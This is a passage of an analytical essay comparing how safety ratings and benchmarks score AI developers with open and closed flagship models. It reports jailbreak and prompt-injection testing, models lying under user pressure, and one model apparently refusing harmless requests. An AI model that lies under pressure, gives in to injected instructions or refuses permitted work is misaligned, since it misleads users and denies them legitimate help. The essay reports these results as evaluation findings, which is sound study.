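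The index doesn't score weight security, because companies disclose too little about how they protect their weights from theft. The institute looks instead at how companies assess the cyber risks of their models. A closed developer that protects its weights well therefore gets no credit for one of the main advantages of keeping them closed. One that protects them badly loses no points, although a thief could remove all the safeguards that depend on its servers.

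### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in the July index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalised open-source efforts. It argued that companies using its models can fine-tune them, choose how to deploy them and add the safety controls they need. It also objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone, and argued that open models are a check on that power because outsiders can examine them.

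The indicators support parts of this complaint. The fine-tuning indicator penalises Mistral for releasing its flagship's weights. No indicator covers safety controls that customers add, although a bank or hospital that runs Mistral's model may have strict ones. The index also gives no direct credit for examination after release, because its two indicators on outside scrutiny cover testing before release and reviews that the developer commissions. The Future of Life Institute itself lists concentration of power, which Mistral says open models help prevent, among the harms that its Current Harms domain fails to capture.

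But the objection can't explain most of Mistral's low score. Mistral has published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey. The institute found no public mention of external testing before release, no bug bounty and no dangerous-capability evaluations for Large 3. Reviewers thought Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI. The institute recommended that Mistral publish a framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its benchmark results, all of which it could do without closing its weights.

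Z.ai's flagship was also open, yet its overall score, though low, was more than twice Mistral's. Z.ai answered the survey, and the institute credited it with some safety research built into its products and some infrastructure for responding to incidents.

### SaferAI's criteria for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for SaferAI, assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

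Release mode matters most for risk treatment, which includes containment and deployment measures. Containment measures are security controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself to another computer. Deployment measures are safeguards against misuse, such as fine-tuning a model to behave safely, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Open release rules out containment and limits filtering and monitoring to the developer's own service.

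SaferAI scores commitments rather than current practice. Stelling and colleagues say that a company should define measurable levels of risk and state in advance which controls it must have in place at each level. It should also commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve those controls. An open-weight developer could score well by promising to keep private the weights of any model that crosses a defined danger level, and could still release models below that level without breaking its promise.

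The criteria also cover assurance processes, which provide positive evidence of safety where containment or deployment measures are insufficient. A company might argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, that its controls would prevent harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Open release weakens the last two arguments, because users can remove the controls and retrain the model's behaviour. It weakens the first argument less, provided that users can't easily teach the model dangerous abilities.

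SaferAI rates published safety frameworks, and few open-weight developers have one. The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not published a framework, though reviewers gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments. Developers can write a framework without keeping their weights closed. Z.ai has since helped Concordia AI write one for open-weight developers in general, as Tse and colleagues describe. But because those four companies had no framework, SaferAI's scores can't show how a developer with an open flagship model would score with a good one.

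### The dispute over AI Lab Watch

*Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) presented a scorecard of actions that AI developers could take to improve safety. Its deployment section first asked developers to keep their most powerful models private or offer them through an API. Alternatively, a developer could name a risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. Other criteria in the section asked for particular safeguards, including identity checks on customers and enforcement against misuse.

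Dan Hendrycks objected in the comments. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which supplies one of the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index. He thought the word "deployment" suggested questions about things like output filters, but the criteria seemed to penalise open release itself, which he found odd because open release wasn't clearly bad at the time. If the section was mainly a penalty for releasing weights, he wanted Stein-Perlman to label it as one. He also disputed the claim that Meta released all its weights, since it had held back many image and video models over concerns about deepfakes.

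Another commenter, who had given feedback on the scorecard before its launch, at first thought Hendrycks was wrong, but then agreed and called the problem a bug. The opening criterion allowed a developer to release weights if it had a good policy for assessing risk. The criteria that followed contradicted this by requiring safeguards that no one can impose consistently on downloaded copies. Many of those safeguards also weren't worthwhile for the weak models of 2024. The commenter suggested giving credit for a credible plan to introduce them when models became powerful enough.

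Stein-Perlman accepted much of this. He suggested that a developer should pass the criterion on identity checks if it used them or showed that it was prepared to introduce them at a reasonable level of risk. He admitted that some wording on his site, which described private weights as a requirement of the criteria, contradicted this principle. He had not fixed this earlier because he didn't think it would change any company's score.

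The commenter made an exception for security. A developer can plan identity checks in advance, but the commenter couldn't think of a fully convincing way for a developer to show that it would protect its weights without already protecting them. Hendrycks separately called the scorecard's security scores suspicious. He thought large technology companies should do better than start-ups such as Anthropic and OpenAI because they have long experience of protecting their systems.

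In May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a replacement scorecard with entirely rewritten content in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). He wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. Under the new misuse category, companies are expected to have protections ready for models they offer through an API by the time those models could enable a catastrophe. This wording removes both problems the commenters raised, since it doesn't require API safeguards for downloaded copies or weak models. The announcement doesn't mention open weights, so the change may not have been a response to the dispute.

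The revision created a different gap because the misuse category, as worded, covers only models offered through an API, not catastrophic misuse of downloaded copies. Under a separate category, companies are expected to prepare to protect their weights and code from the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. A developer that published its strongest model at that stage would miss this goal for that model. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, before these questions became pressing for the companies he rated.

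### Openness and transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, produced the opposite ranking on average. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every domain.

Some of this advantage may come directly from releasing weights, because the indicators include a model's size and architecture, which people can usually learn from the weights. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, so even a company known for open releases, such as Mistral, can disclose very little.

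Three of the best-known open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, scored in the bottom half. Alibaba scored 26 out of 100 and DeepSeek 32. The open-weight group's lead must therefore come mainly from its other two members. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. That score alone contributes 19 points to the five-member group's average.

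The open-weight group also led in the downstream domain, which covers subjects such as usage data and a model's effects after release. Open release should lower a developer's score most in this domain, because the developer can't observe how people use downloaded copies. Either this lack of information had little effect on the scores, or one or two very forthcoming companies made up for it.

Stanford CRFM also grouped the companies by business model. The four that sell to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and the two that serve mainly consumers. In the upstream domain, which covers how a company builds its model, the four earned about five times as many points on average. IBM sells mainly to businesses, so it probably raises the average for that group as well as for open-weight developers. Thirteen companies are too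 few to show how much of IBM's transparency comes from its release mode and how much from its customers' demands.

Changes in scores over time suggest that open release doesn't keep a company transparent. Meta's score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, while it was still publishing its main models. Mistral's fell by 37 points and OpenAI's by 14. The researchers had made several indicators harder to meet and added others, which probably explains part of these falls, but IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, raised their scores substantially under the same changes.

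The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers collected the information themselves for six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Closed developers' scores varied widely. Anthropic came second among the six companies scored in all three editions, although it hadn't submitted a report. xAI, which also didn't submit a report, tied with the image-generation company Midjourney for the lowest score, 14.

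## How much of the score gap remains when release mode is held fixed?

Open release could lower a developer's score on some criteria, and the scores allow a rough estimate of how much it did. The table gives the grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 and the release mode of each company's flagship at the evidence cut-off in June.

| Company | Flagship | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
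|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Closed | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Open | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | Closed | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Closed | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
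| DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Open | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The six companies with closed flagships average 1.63 and the three with open flagships average 0.56, a gap of 1.07 points. The gap between safety-branded developers and the rest is larger. Anthropic scores 1.56 points above the other eight companies' average of 1.10. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also count as safety-branded, the three average 2.32 and the other six 0.75, which is also a gap of 1.56 before rounding. The question is how much of that 1.56 remains among companies with the same release mode.

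### Letter grades are too coarse for exact arithmetic

The institute publishes overall scores to two decimal places but gives domain results only as letters. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus moves a grade by 0.3. Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ (2.3), though it is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 appears as an F, though it is just short of a D- (0.7). The institute evidently rounds down, so an F can stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. It isn't fully consistent, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

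Averaging the numerical values of the six letters therefore gives every company too low a score. Meta gets 1.05 instead of 1.32. Z.ai gets 0.57 and Alibaba 0.68, which reverses their published order. The calculations below start from the published overall scores and treat each domain letter as a range, so a B- means between 2.7 and 3.0.

### Leaving out the criteria that depend on release mode

Every indicator in the Current Harms domain depends at least partly on release mode, so the simplest correction is to leave that domain out. Anthropic's six domain scores total 6 × 2.66 = 15.96. Subtracting 2.7 to 3.0 for its B- in that domain leaves a five-domain average of 2.59 to 2.65. DeepSeek's six scores total 2.82, and subtracting 0.7 to 1.0 for its D- leaves an average of 0.36 to 0.42. Leaving the domain out changes Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek from 2.19 to between 2.17 and 2.29.

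The same correction does not narrow the gap between companies with closed and open flagships, which goes from 1.07 to between 1.07 and 1.23. On Current Harms, reviewers gave two closed developers, xAI and Meta, an F and a D-, while Z.ai got a C-. Removing the domain therefore helps xAI and Meta and hurts Z.ai.

Dropping a domain gives the other five more weight, which can by itself increase a lead. An alternative is to keep Current Harms and give DeepSeek the same score in it as Anthropic. That reduces Anthropic's lead from 2.19 to between 1.81 and 1.91, so on this measure Current Harms accounts for less than a fifth of the lead.

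Five indicators in other domains also depend partly on release mode: bug bounties, risk treatment, support for external safety research, system prompts and incident reporting. Without scores for individual indicators, their exact effect is unknown, but we can calculate an upper limit. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, these five make up about 14% of the overall score. If Anthropic had received an A+ on all five and DeepSeek zero, they would account for 0.14 × 4.3, or about 0.6 points, of the gap. Subtracting that too would still leave Anthropic about 1.2 points ahead, more than half of its original lead.

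The true effect is probably much smaller than this ceiling. Anthropic earned only a D+ for Existential Safety, so it is unlikely to have received top marks throughout. DeepSeek also did relevant work on one of the five. The Future of Life Institute recorded that the company releases intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), which are useful to outside researchers.

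None of the four indicators in Governance and Accountability depends on release mode. Anthropic got a B in that category and DeepSeek an F, so their scores are at least 2.3 points apart, more than their gap on the overall index.

### The same correction in SaferAI's table

SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks are better suited to this exercise because Stelling and colleagues give percentages for four equally weighted dimensions. The last column below is the average without risk treatment, the dimension where release mode matters most.

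| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall | Without risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 31.7% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 24.3% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 21.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 18.3% |
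| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 15.0% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% | 16.0% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 19.7% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 16.0% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 12.0% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% | 10.7% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 6.3% |

Meta is the useful comparison because it was still releasing the weights of its main models when it wrote the framework that SaferAI scored. Anthropic scored 13 points higher than Meta overall. Excluding the risk treatment score, Anthropic averages (26 + 21 + 49) ÷ 3 = 32.0 and Meta averages (23 + 27 + 15) ÷ 3 = 21.7, so the gap falls to about 10 points.

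Risk treatment contributes 5.25 of the 13 points, a quarter of the 21-point difference in that column. Risk governance contributes 8.5 points and risk identification 0.75, while Meta's better score on risk analysis reduces the gap by 1.5. If Meta had the same risk treatment score as Anthropic, Anthropic would still lead by 7.75 points, nearly all of it from governance.

Governance in this scheme includes who makes decisions about risk, who audits them and what the board sees. One criterion Stelling and colleagues used was whether a developer had a dedicated executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and the median developer scored zero. A company that publishes its weights can appoint such an executive as easily as one that doesn't.

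Even the 5.25 points from risk treatment overstate the effect of release mode, because risk treatment also covers how rigorously a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic had the highest testing score of the twelve developers (64%) and was the only one to get full marks for saying how often it would test.

The paper's text gives Meta 30% for risk analysis, but its tables give 27%. The higher number would cut Anthropic's lead by about one more point. The scores are also for Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to reverse the weakening of its pause commitments in the new version. SaferAI's figures for Anthropic may be too high for its current framework, although the institute's reviewers, who saw the newer text, still gave it the best grade of the nine.

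### Closed developers compared with one another

Subtracting criteria requires guessing how much each one counts. Comparing only companies with closed flagships avoids this, since none of them can have lost points for openly releasing their strongest model.

The six developers' scores range from xAI's 0.65 to Anthropic's 2.66. This 2.01-point spread is nearly twice the gap between the closed and open averages. Two of the six, xAI and Alibaba, scored slightly below Z.ai, whose flagship was open.

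The next table shows the safety-branded developers' lead over different comparison groups. The last column counts Meta and Alibaba as open, because their practices may owe more to their years of open release than to the flagships they had in June. Meta had closed its flagship only in April 2026, two months before the institute's cut-off, and Alibaba had published the weights of many of its models.

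| Who counts as safety-branded | Lead over all other companies | Lead over others with closed flagships | Same, with Meta and Alibaba counted as open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.56 | 1.37 | 1.67 |

Holding release mode fixed leaves 1.23 of the 1.56 points under the narrow definition of a safety brand and 1.37 under the broad one. In the last column, the result ranges from about two-thirds of the original lead to slightly more than all of it. The figure of 1.67 depends on a single company, because xAI is then the only closed developer outside the safety-branded group. With nine companies, moving one or two between categories changes the result by 0.2 or 0.3 points, so none of these numbers is very precise, but most of the lead remains in every case.

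Alibaba and Z.ai are the closest thing in the index to a matched pair. Both are Chinese and neither has published a safety framework, but in June Alibaba's flagship model was closed and Z.ai's was open. Alibaba scored 0.87 and Z.ai 0.88, with the same letter grade in every domain except governance, where Alibaba got a D- and Z.ai an F. DeepSeek, the third Chinese company, scored well below both. The match is imperfect because Z.ai answered the institute's survey and Alibaba didn't, but I see no sign in this comparison that closing a flagship raises a score by itself.

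SaferAI's table includes closed developers that the institute doesn't grade. Amazon and Microsoft, which mainly sell access to AI through their cloud services and don't market themselves on safety, scored 18% each, and xAI scored 16%. Anthropic led these three by about 17 points on average, compared with 13 points over Meta. Holding release mode fixed therefore widens Anthropic's lead in this scheme.

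Amazon and Microsoft even scored higher than Anthropic on containment, the criterion most closely tied to keeping weights secret. Amazon scored 74% and Microsoft 49%, against 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on its security infrastructure, including the encryption standards it uses. The scores partly support Hendrycks's suspicion that large technology companies are better at security than start-ups, though Meta scored only 10%. A developer can evidently do very well on the part of a rating that favours closed weights and still finish 16 points behind overall.

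xAI shows how little a closed developer may do with its advantages. It scored 0% for containment, since its framework said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and 5% for risk treatment as a whole. Meta, which was giving its models away, scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A draft of that framework had contained specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out.

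Of the three explanations for the score gap, these results best fit the one in which closed weights are merely correlated with something else that raises scores. They don't identify that other factor. Money alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all earn far more than Anthropic. Either a real difference in concern for safety or a greater willingness to document things publicly would produce the pattern.

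### Precautions that any developer can take

Any developer can publish a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy, or answer a questionnaire. If developers with open flagships also score badly on these items, the mechanics of open release cannot be the reason.

The policy score in the table is the institute's own 0-to-10 rating of how well a company's whistleblowing arrangements match international standards.

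| Company | Flagship, June 2026 | Published a safety framework | Published a full whistleblowing policy | Policy score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Yes | Yes | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed | Yes | Yes | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | Yes | No | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | Closed | Yes | No | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Open | No | No | 0.0 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Closed | No | No | 0.5 | No |
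| xAI | Closed | Yes | No | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | Open | No | No | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | Open | No | No | 0.5 | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI took all three steps, Google DeepMind and Meta took two, Z.ai and xAI took one, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral took none. Sorting the companies by this count matches the institute's ranking, except that Alibaba finished above xAI. Part of the agreement is circular, because all three steps count toward the index. But companies with closed flagships took an average of 1.8 steps and those with open flagships took 0.3, so a good part of the 1.07-point gap between the groups comes from steps that open developers could take without withdrawing any weights.

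The case of safety frameworks is the clearest, because many companies had promised to publish one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included that promise. Stelling and colleagues count twelve that kept it, the same twelve in their table above. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison from the testing organisation METR, lists the same companies. Six other signatories had published nothing:

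- 01.AI, a Chinese start-up
- Inflection AI, an American start-up
- MiniMax, a Chinese developer
- Mistral
- the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi
- Zhipu AI, the former name of Z.ai

All of the developers that broke the promise, except Inflection, are known for releasing weights, so open developers were much more likely to break it. But open weights didn't make the promise impossible to keep. Meta wrote its framework while its main models were open, and NVIDIA, which also publishes weights, has one too. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework is one of nine that set conditions for halting deployment and one of eight that set them for halting development.

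Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. They and Z.ai did sign a much more general set of safety commitments from a Chinese government research institute. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that Chinese companies may make few voluntary promises partly because they look to regulators for direction. That may explain some of the missing frameworks, but not Mistral's, since Mistral is French and had signed the Seoul commitments.

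Whistleblowing scores depend on disclosure as much as on good policy, because the institute gave no points where it found no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, but it scored 5.6, partly because it described its internal one in the survey. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel but has published neither in detail. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing. A high score is also weak evidence of how a company treats people who speak up. Meta scored 4.7, though the reviewers complained that it enforces an agreement forbidding a former employee to criticise it.

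Whether a company answered the survey has the weakest link with release mode. Of the four that didn't answer, xAI and Alibaba had closed flagship models, while DeepSeek and Mistral had open ones. It was the first time since the opening edition that xAI had failed to respond.

### Two ratings that disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

All of these calculations take the ratings as given, but for some companies the rating schemes differ by more than the corrections change the scores. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the Future of Life Institute's index, DeepMind scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32.

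The schemes measure different things. SaferAI scores only the commitments in a company's framework, and Meta's framework is more explicit than DeepMind's about threat scenarios and plans for monitoring after release. DeepMind's uses looser phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the institute also consider published research and the tests that companies report for particular models, and DeepMind has done more of both.

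Removing risk treatment from SaferAI's table widens Meta's narrow lead over DeepMind to more than three points, as one would expect if that dimension had counted against an open developer. But this change is small compared with the difference between how SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rate the two companies.

The disagreement also weakens any claim about safety-branded developers as a group. In SaferAI's table, Anthropic and OpenAI lead, while Google DeepMind's 20% is close to the scores of Amazon and Microsoft, and its framework earned only 12% for governance. On the institute's index, all three are well ahead. Whether a safety brand goes with a higher score therefore depends on which companies count as having one and on who does the rating. Anthropic is the only company for which the answer is the same throughout.

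### The comparison that nobody can make

Sorting the nine companies by safety brand and release mode gives a table with four cells. The scores come from the institute, and the two disputed cases are in the safety-branded row.

| | Closed flagship | Open flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-branded | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 | None |
| Not safety-branded | Meta 1.32, Alibaba 0.87, xAI 0.65 | Z.ai 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33 |

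No clearly safety-branded developer releases the weights of its strongest model, so the cell for safety-branded developers with open-weight flagships is empty. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma series don't fill it because they aren't flagships.

Comparing closed developers shows only how much higher safety-branded companies score among those that keep their weights private. Nobody has observed how a company like Anthropic would score if it published its flagship model's weights. It might keep almost all of its lead, since most of that lead comes from governance, frameworks and disclosure, or it might lose much of it, because reviewers could treat the release as proof that the company had abandoned its principles.

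Statistical adjustment can't show how much of the gap remains when release mode is held fixed, because the data include no safety-branded company with an open flagship. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. A simple model could predict the missing score by assuming that opening a flagship lowers every company's score by the same amount. Among companies without a safety brand, those with closed flagships average 0.95 and those with open flagships 0.56. Subtracting that difference of 0.39 from the safety-branded average of 2.32 gives a predicted score of 1.93. But the prediction rests entirely on the assumption of an equal effect, which can't be tested with these data. More detailed scores for the same nine companies would not help.

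The 0.39 figure is an unreliable estimate of how much openness lowers a developer's score, because the three companies with open flagships also differ from the closed ones in country, size and distance from the frontier. The fourth cell may also be empty because safety-branded developers close their weights out of concern about misuse, in which case release mode is partly a mediator.

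## Do open-weight models behave less safely before anyone modifies them?

The behaviour of individual models provides evidence about how much release mode matters, a question that company grades can't settle. Developers train refusals, honesty and resistance to manipulation into a model before release, using the same methods whether the weights will be open or closed. If an unmodified open model answers dangerous requests that a closed one declines, the difference comes mostly from the developers' choices.

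Release mode can still affect a model's safety indirectly. A developer that expects users to strip out refusals has less reason to spend money on refusal training. A developer that runs filters on its own service can also rely less on refusals in the model itself. Meta, by contrast, gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training.

### Eight models on four sets of tests

The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers results it had collected in May 2026 from four public sets of tests. It had results for all nine companies except Meta.

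- **HELM Safety**, from Stanford, averages five tests: resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of plainly harmful requests, social bias, resistance to hostile probing, and the balance between caution and helpfulness. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
- **AIR-Bench 2024** consists of 5,694 requests that break government regulations or company policies, in 314 categories. The score is the share of them that the model appropriately refuses, so higher is better.
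- **TrustLLM** covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. Higher is better.
- **The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard** averages six tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to attacks. Lower is better.

| Model | Weights | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | TrustLLM (higher is better) | CAIS average (lower is better) |
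|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | Closed | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.6-Max | Closed | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai GLM 5.1 | Open | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
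| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

HELM Safety is the only set on which all three open models score below all five closed ones. The open models average 0.76 there and the closed ones 0.93. On AIR-Bench, the best and worst of the eight models are both open.

Some of the HELM gap comes from one test, BBQ, which measures social bias. It counts an answer only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a model can fail by using the wrong format. DeepSeek scored 0.49 on BBQ and Mistral 0.14, and both scores count towards their averages. The institute lists Google's score as 0.00, but Google's average of 0.87 covers only the other four tests. If BBQ is left out for everyone, DeepSeek's average rises to 0.89, slightly above Google's.

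Z.ai's results are harder to interpret because GLM 5.1 may have earned part of its AIR-Bench lead by refusing too much. Every request in AIR-Bench breaks a rule, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. XSTest, the HELM test of balance, also includes harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on it, while no other model scored below 0.75. Over-caution can't be the full explanation, though, because GLM 5.1 also had the lowest score of the eight for refusing plainly harmful requests (0.81).

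Small differences in these tables shouldn't carry much weight. Google's AIR-Bench average, for instance, is lower than all four of its category scores, which is impossible for a true average. Several of the tested models also aren't the exact versions the institute lists as flagships. For example, it graded Z.ai on GLM-5, but the test results are for GLM 5.1.

### Virology questions, attacks on agents and lying

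The separate tests in the CAIS average show where open and closed models differ most. The table gives three of them, and lower is better in every column. The institute describes the virology figure as a refusal rate, but it must be the share of hazardous questions the model did not refuse, because it is part of an average where lower is better.

| Model | Weights | Hazardous virology questions not refused (%) | Failures under attack on agents | Lying under pressure |
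|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 42.3 | 44.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 84.0 | 41.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 99.5 | 68.0 | 53.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 43.9 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Closed | 99.5 | No result | 38.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | Open | 98.4 | 75.8 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 100.0 | 90.9 | 32.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 100.0 | 90.9 | 58.6 |

The virology test uses expert-level questions that specialists judged too hazardous to answer. The three open models and the closed models from Google and Alibaba refused almost none of them, while Claude and Grok refused more than half. A developer's reputation for safety doesn't predict the result either. Google DeepMind's model refused far fewer questions than xAI's, even though SaferAI scored xAI's safety framework at 16%. Answering isn't always careless, because the same laboratory advice is useful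 to legitimate virologists. GLM 5.1 refused more rule-breaking requests than any other model on AIR-Bench but almost none of the virology questions, so a developer can train a model to refuse often on some subjects and rarely on others.

The second test covers malicious use and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material read by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). GLM 5.1 did better than Grok and worse than the other three closed models with results.

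The lying test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a user pushes it to. GLM 5.1 did slightly better than Claude, and DeepSeek did better than Google, xAI and Alibaba. The closed models average 33.5 and the open ones 35.7, a difference of about 2 points, compared with 26 points for virology and 25 for attacks on agents.

Those two large gaps are on tests where a provider's filters could help, since a filter can catch a question about a dangerous virus more easily than a dishonest answer on an ordinary subject. That fits the idea that filters produce part of the gap. Another result doesn't fit as well: the open models were also about 20 points worse at judging how likely their own answers were to be right, which a filter can't plausibly improve.

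### Were the closed models' filters running?

The institute's benchmark tables don't record whether providers' filters were on, though testers normally reach closed models through an API, where filters may apply. When DeepSeek compared its models with other companies' models in 2025, it treated the other companies' results as the combined effect of the model and its outside controls, and it counted requests that a filter blocked as safe responses.

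When a test compares a closed model running behind deployment filters with an open model running without them, the closed developer gets credit for the filters, although people read the result as a measure of the model itself.

This effect is hard to measure for most companies because outsiders can't remove a closed provider's filters. DeepSeek published results with and without its own filters for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and for V3, the general model built on the same base.

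After each exchange, DeepSeek's filter compares the user's question with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it uses V3, given a set of safety standards, to assess whether the service should retract the conversation. Only DeepSeek's own service does this automatically, although the company recommends that anyone else who serves R1 build something similar.

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, and then combined them with 2,232 jailbreak templates. A version of GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek reports that the model's verdicts agreed with people's more than 95% of the time in a sample.

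| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Refusals, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 (closed) | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
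| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

On plain questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by two-thirds, which moved it from the worst result in the table to slightly better than Claude. Under jailbreaks, the filter cut unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%. But it also raised R1's refusals of plain questions from about one in eighteen to more than one in four.

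The same thing happened on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests that is also part of HELM Safety. R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it. DeepSeek blames much of the low score on requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so a weak HarmBench result doesn't necessarily mean a model gives dangerous help. Hiding R1's reasoning raised the unfiltered score to 58.0%, so a company can improve its result on such a test by choosing what users see.

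In DeepSeek's test using its safety questions translated into 50 languages, R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it. Claude scored 88.3% and GPT-4o 75.2%. The filter raised R1's score by 11.7 points, close to the 13.1-point difference between GPT-4o and Claude.

These tests have weaknesses. DeepSeek wrote both the questions and the standards that its filter applies, which probably inflates the filtered scores. The judge was a later version of one of the models tested. The unfiltered scores are more believable because they reflect badly on the company that published them. All the models are from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has published the same comparison for the closed flagships of 2026, so the size of the filter's effect in the institute's tables is unknown.

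### The US government's tests

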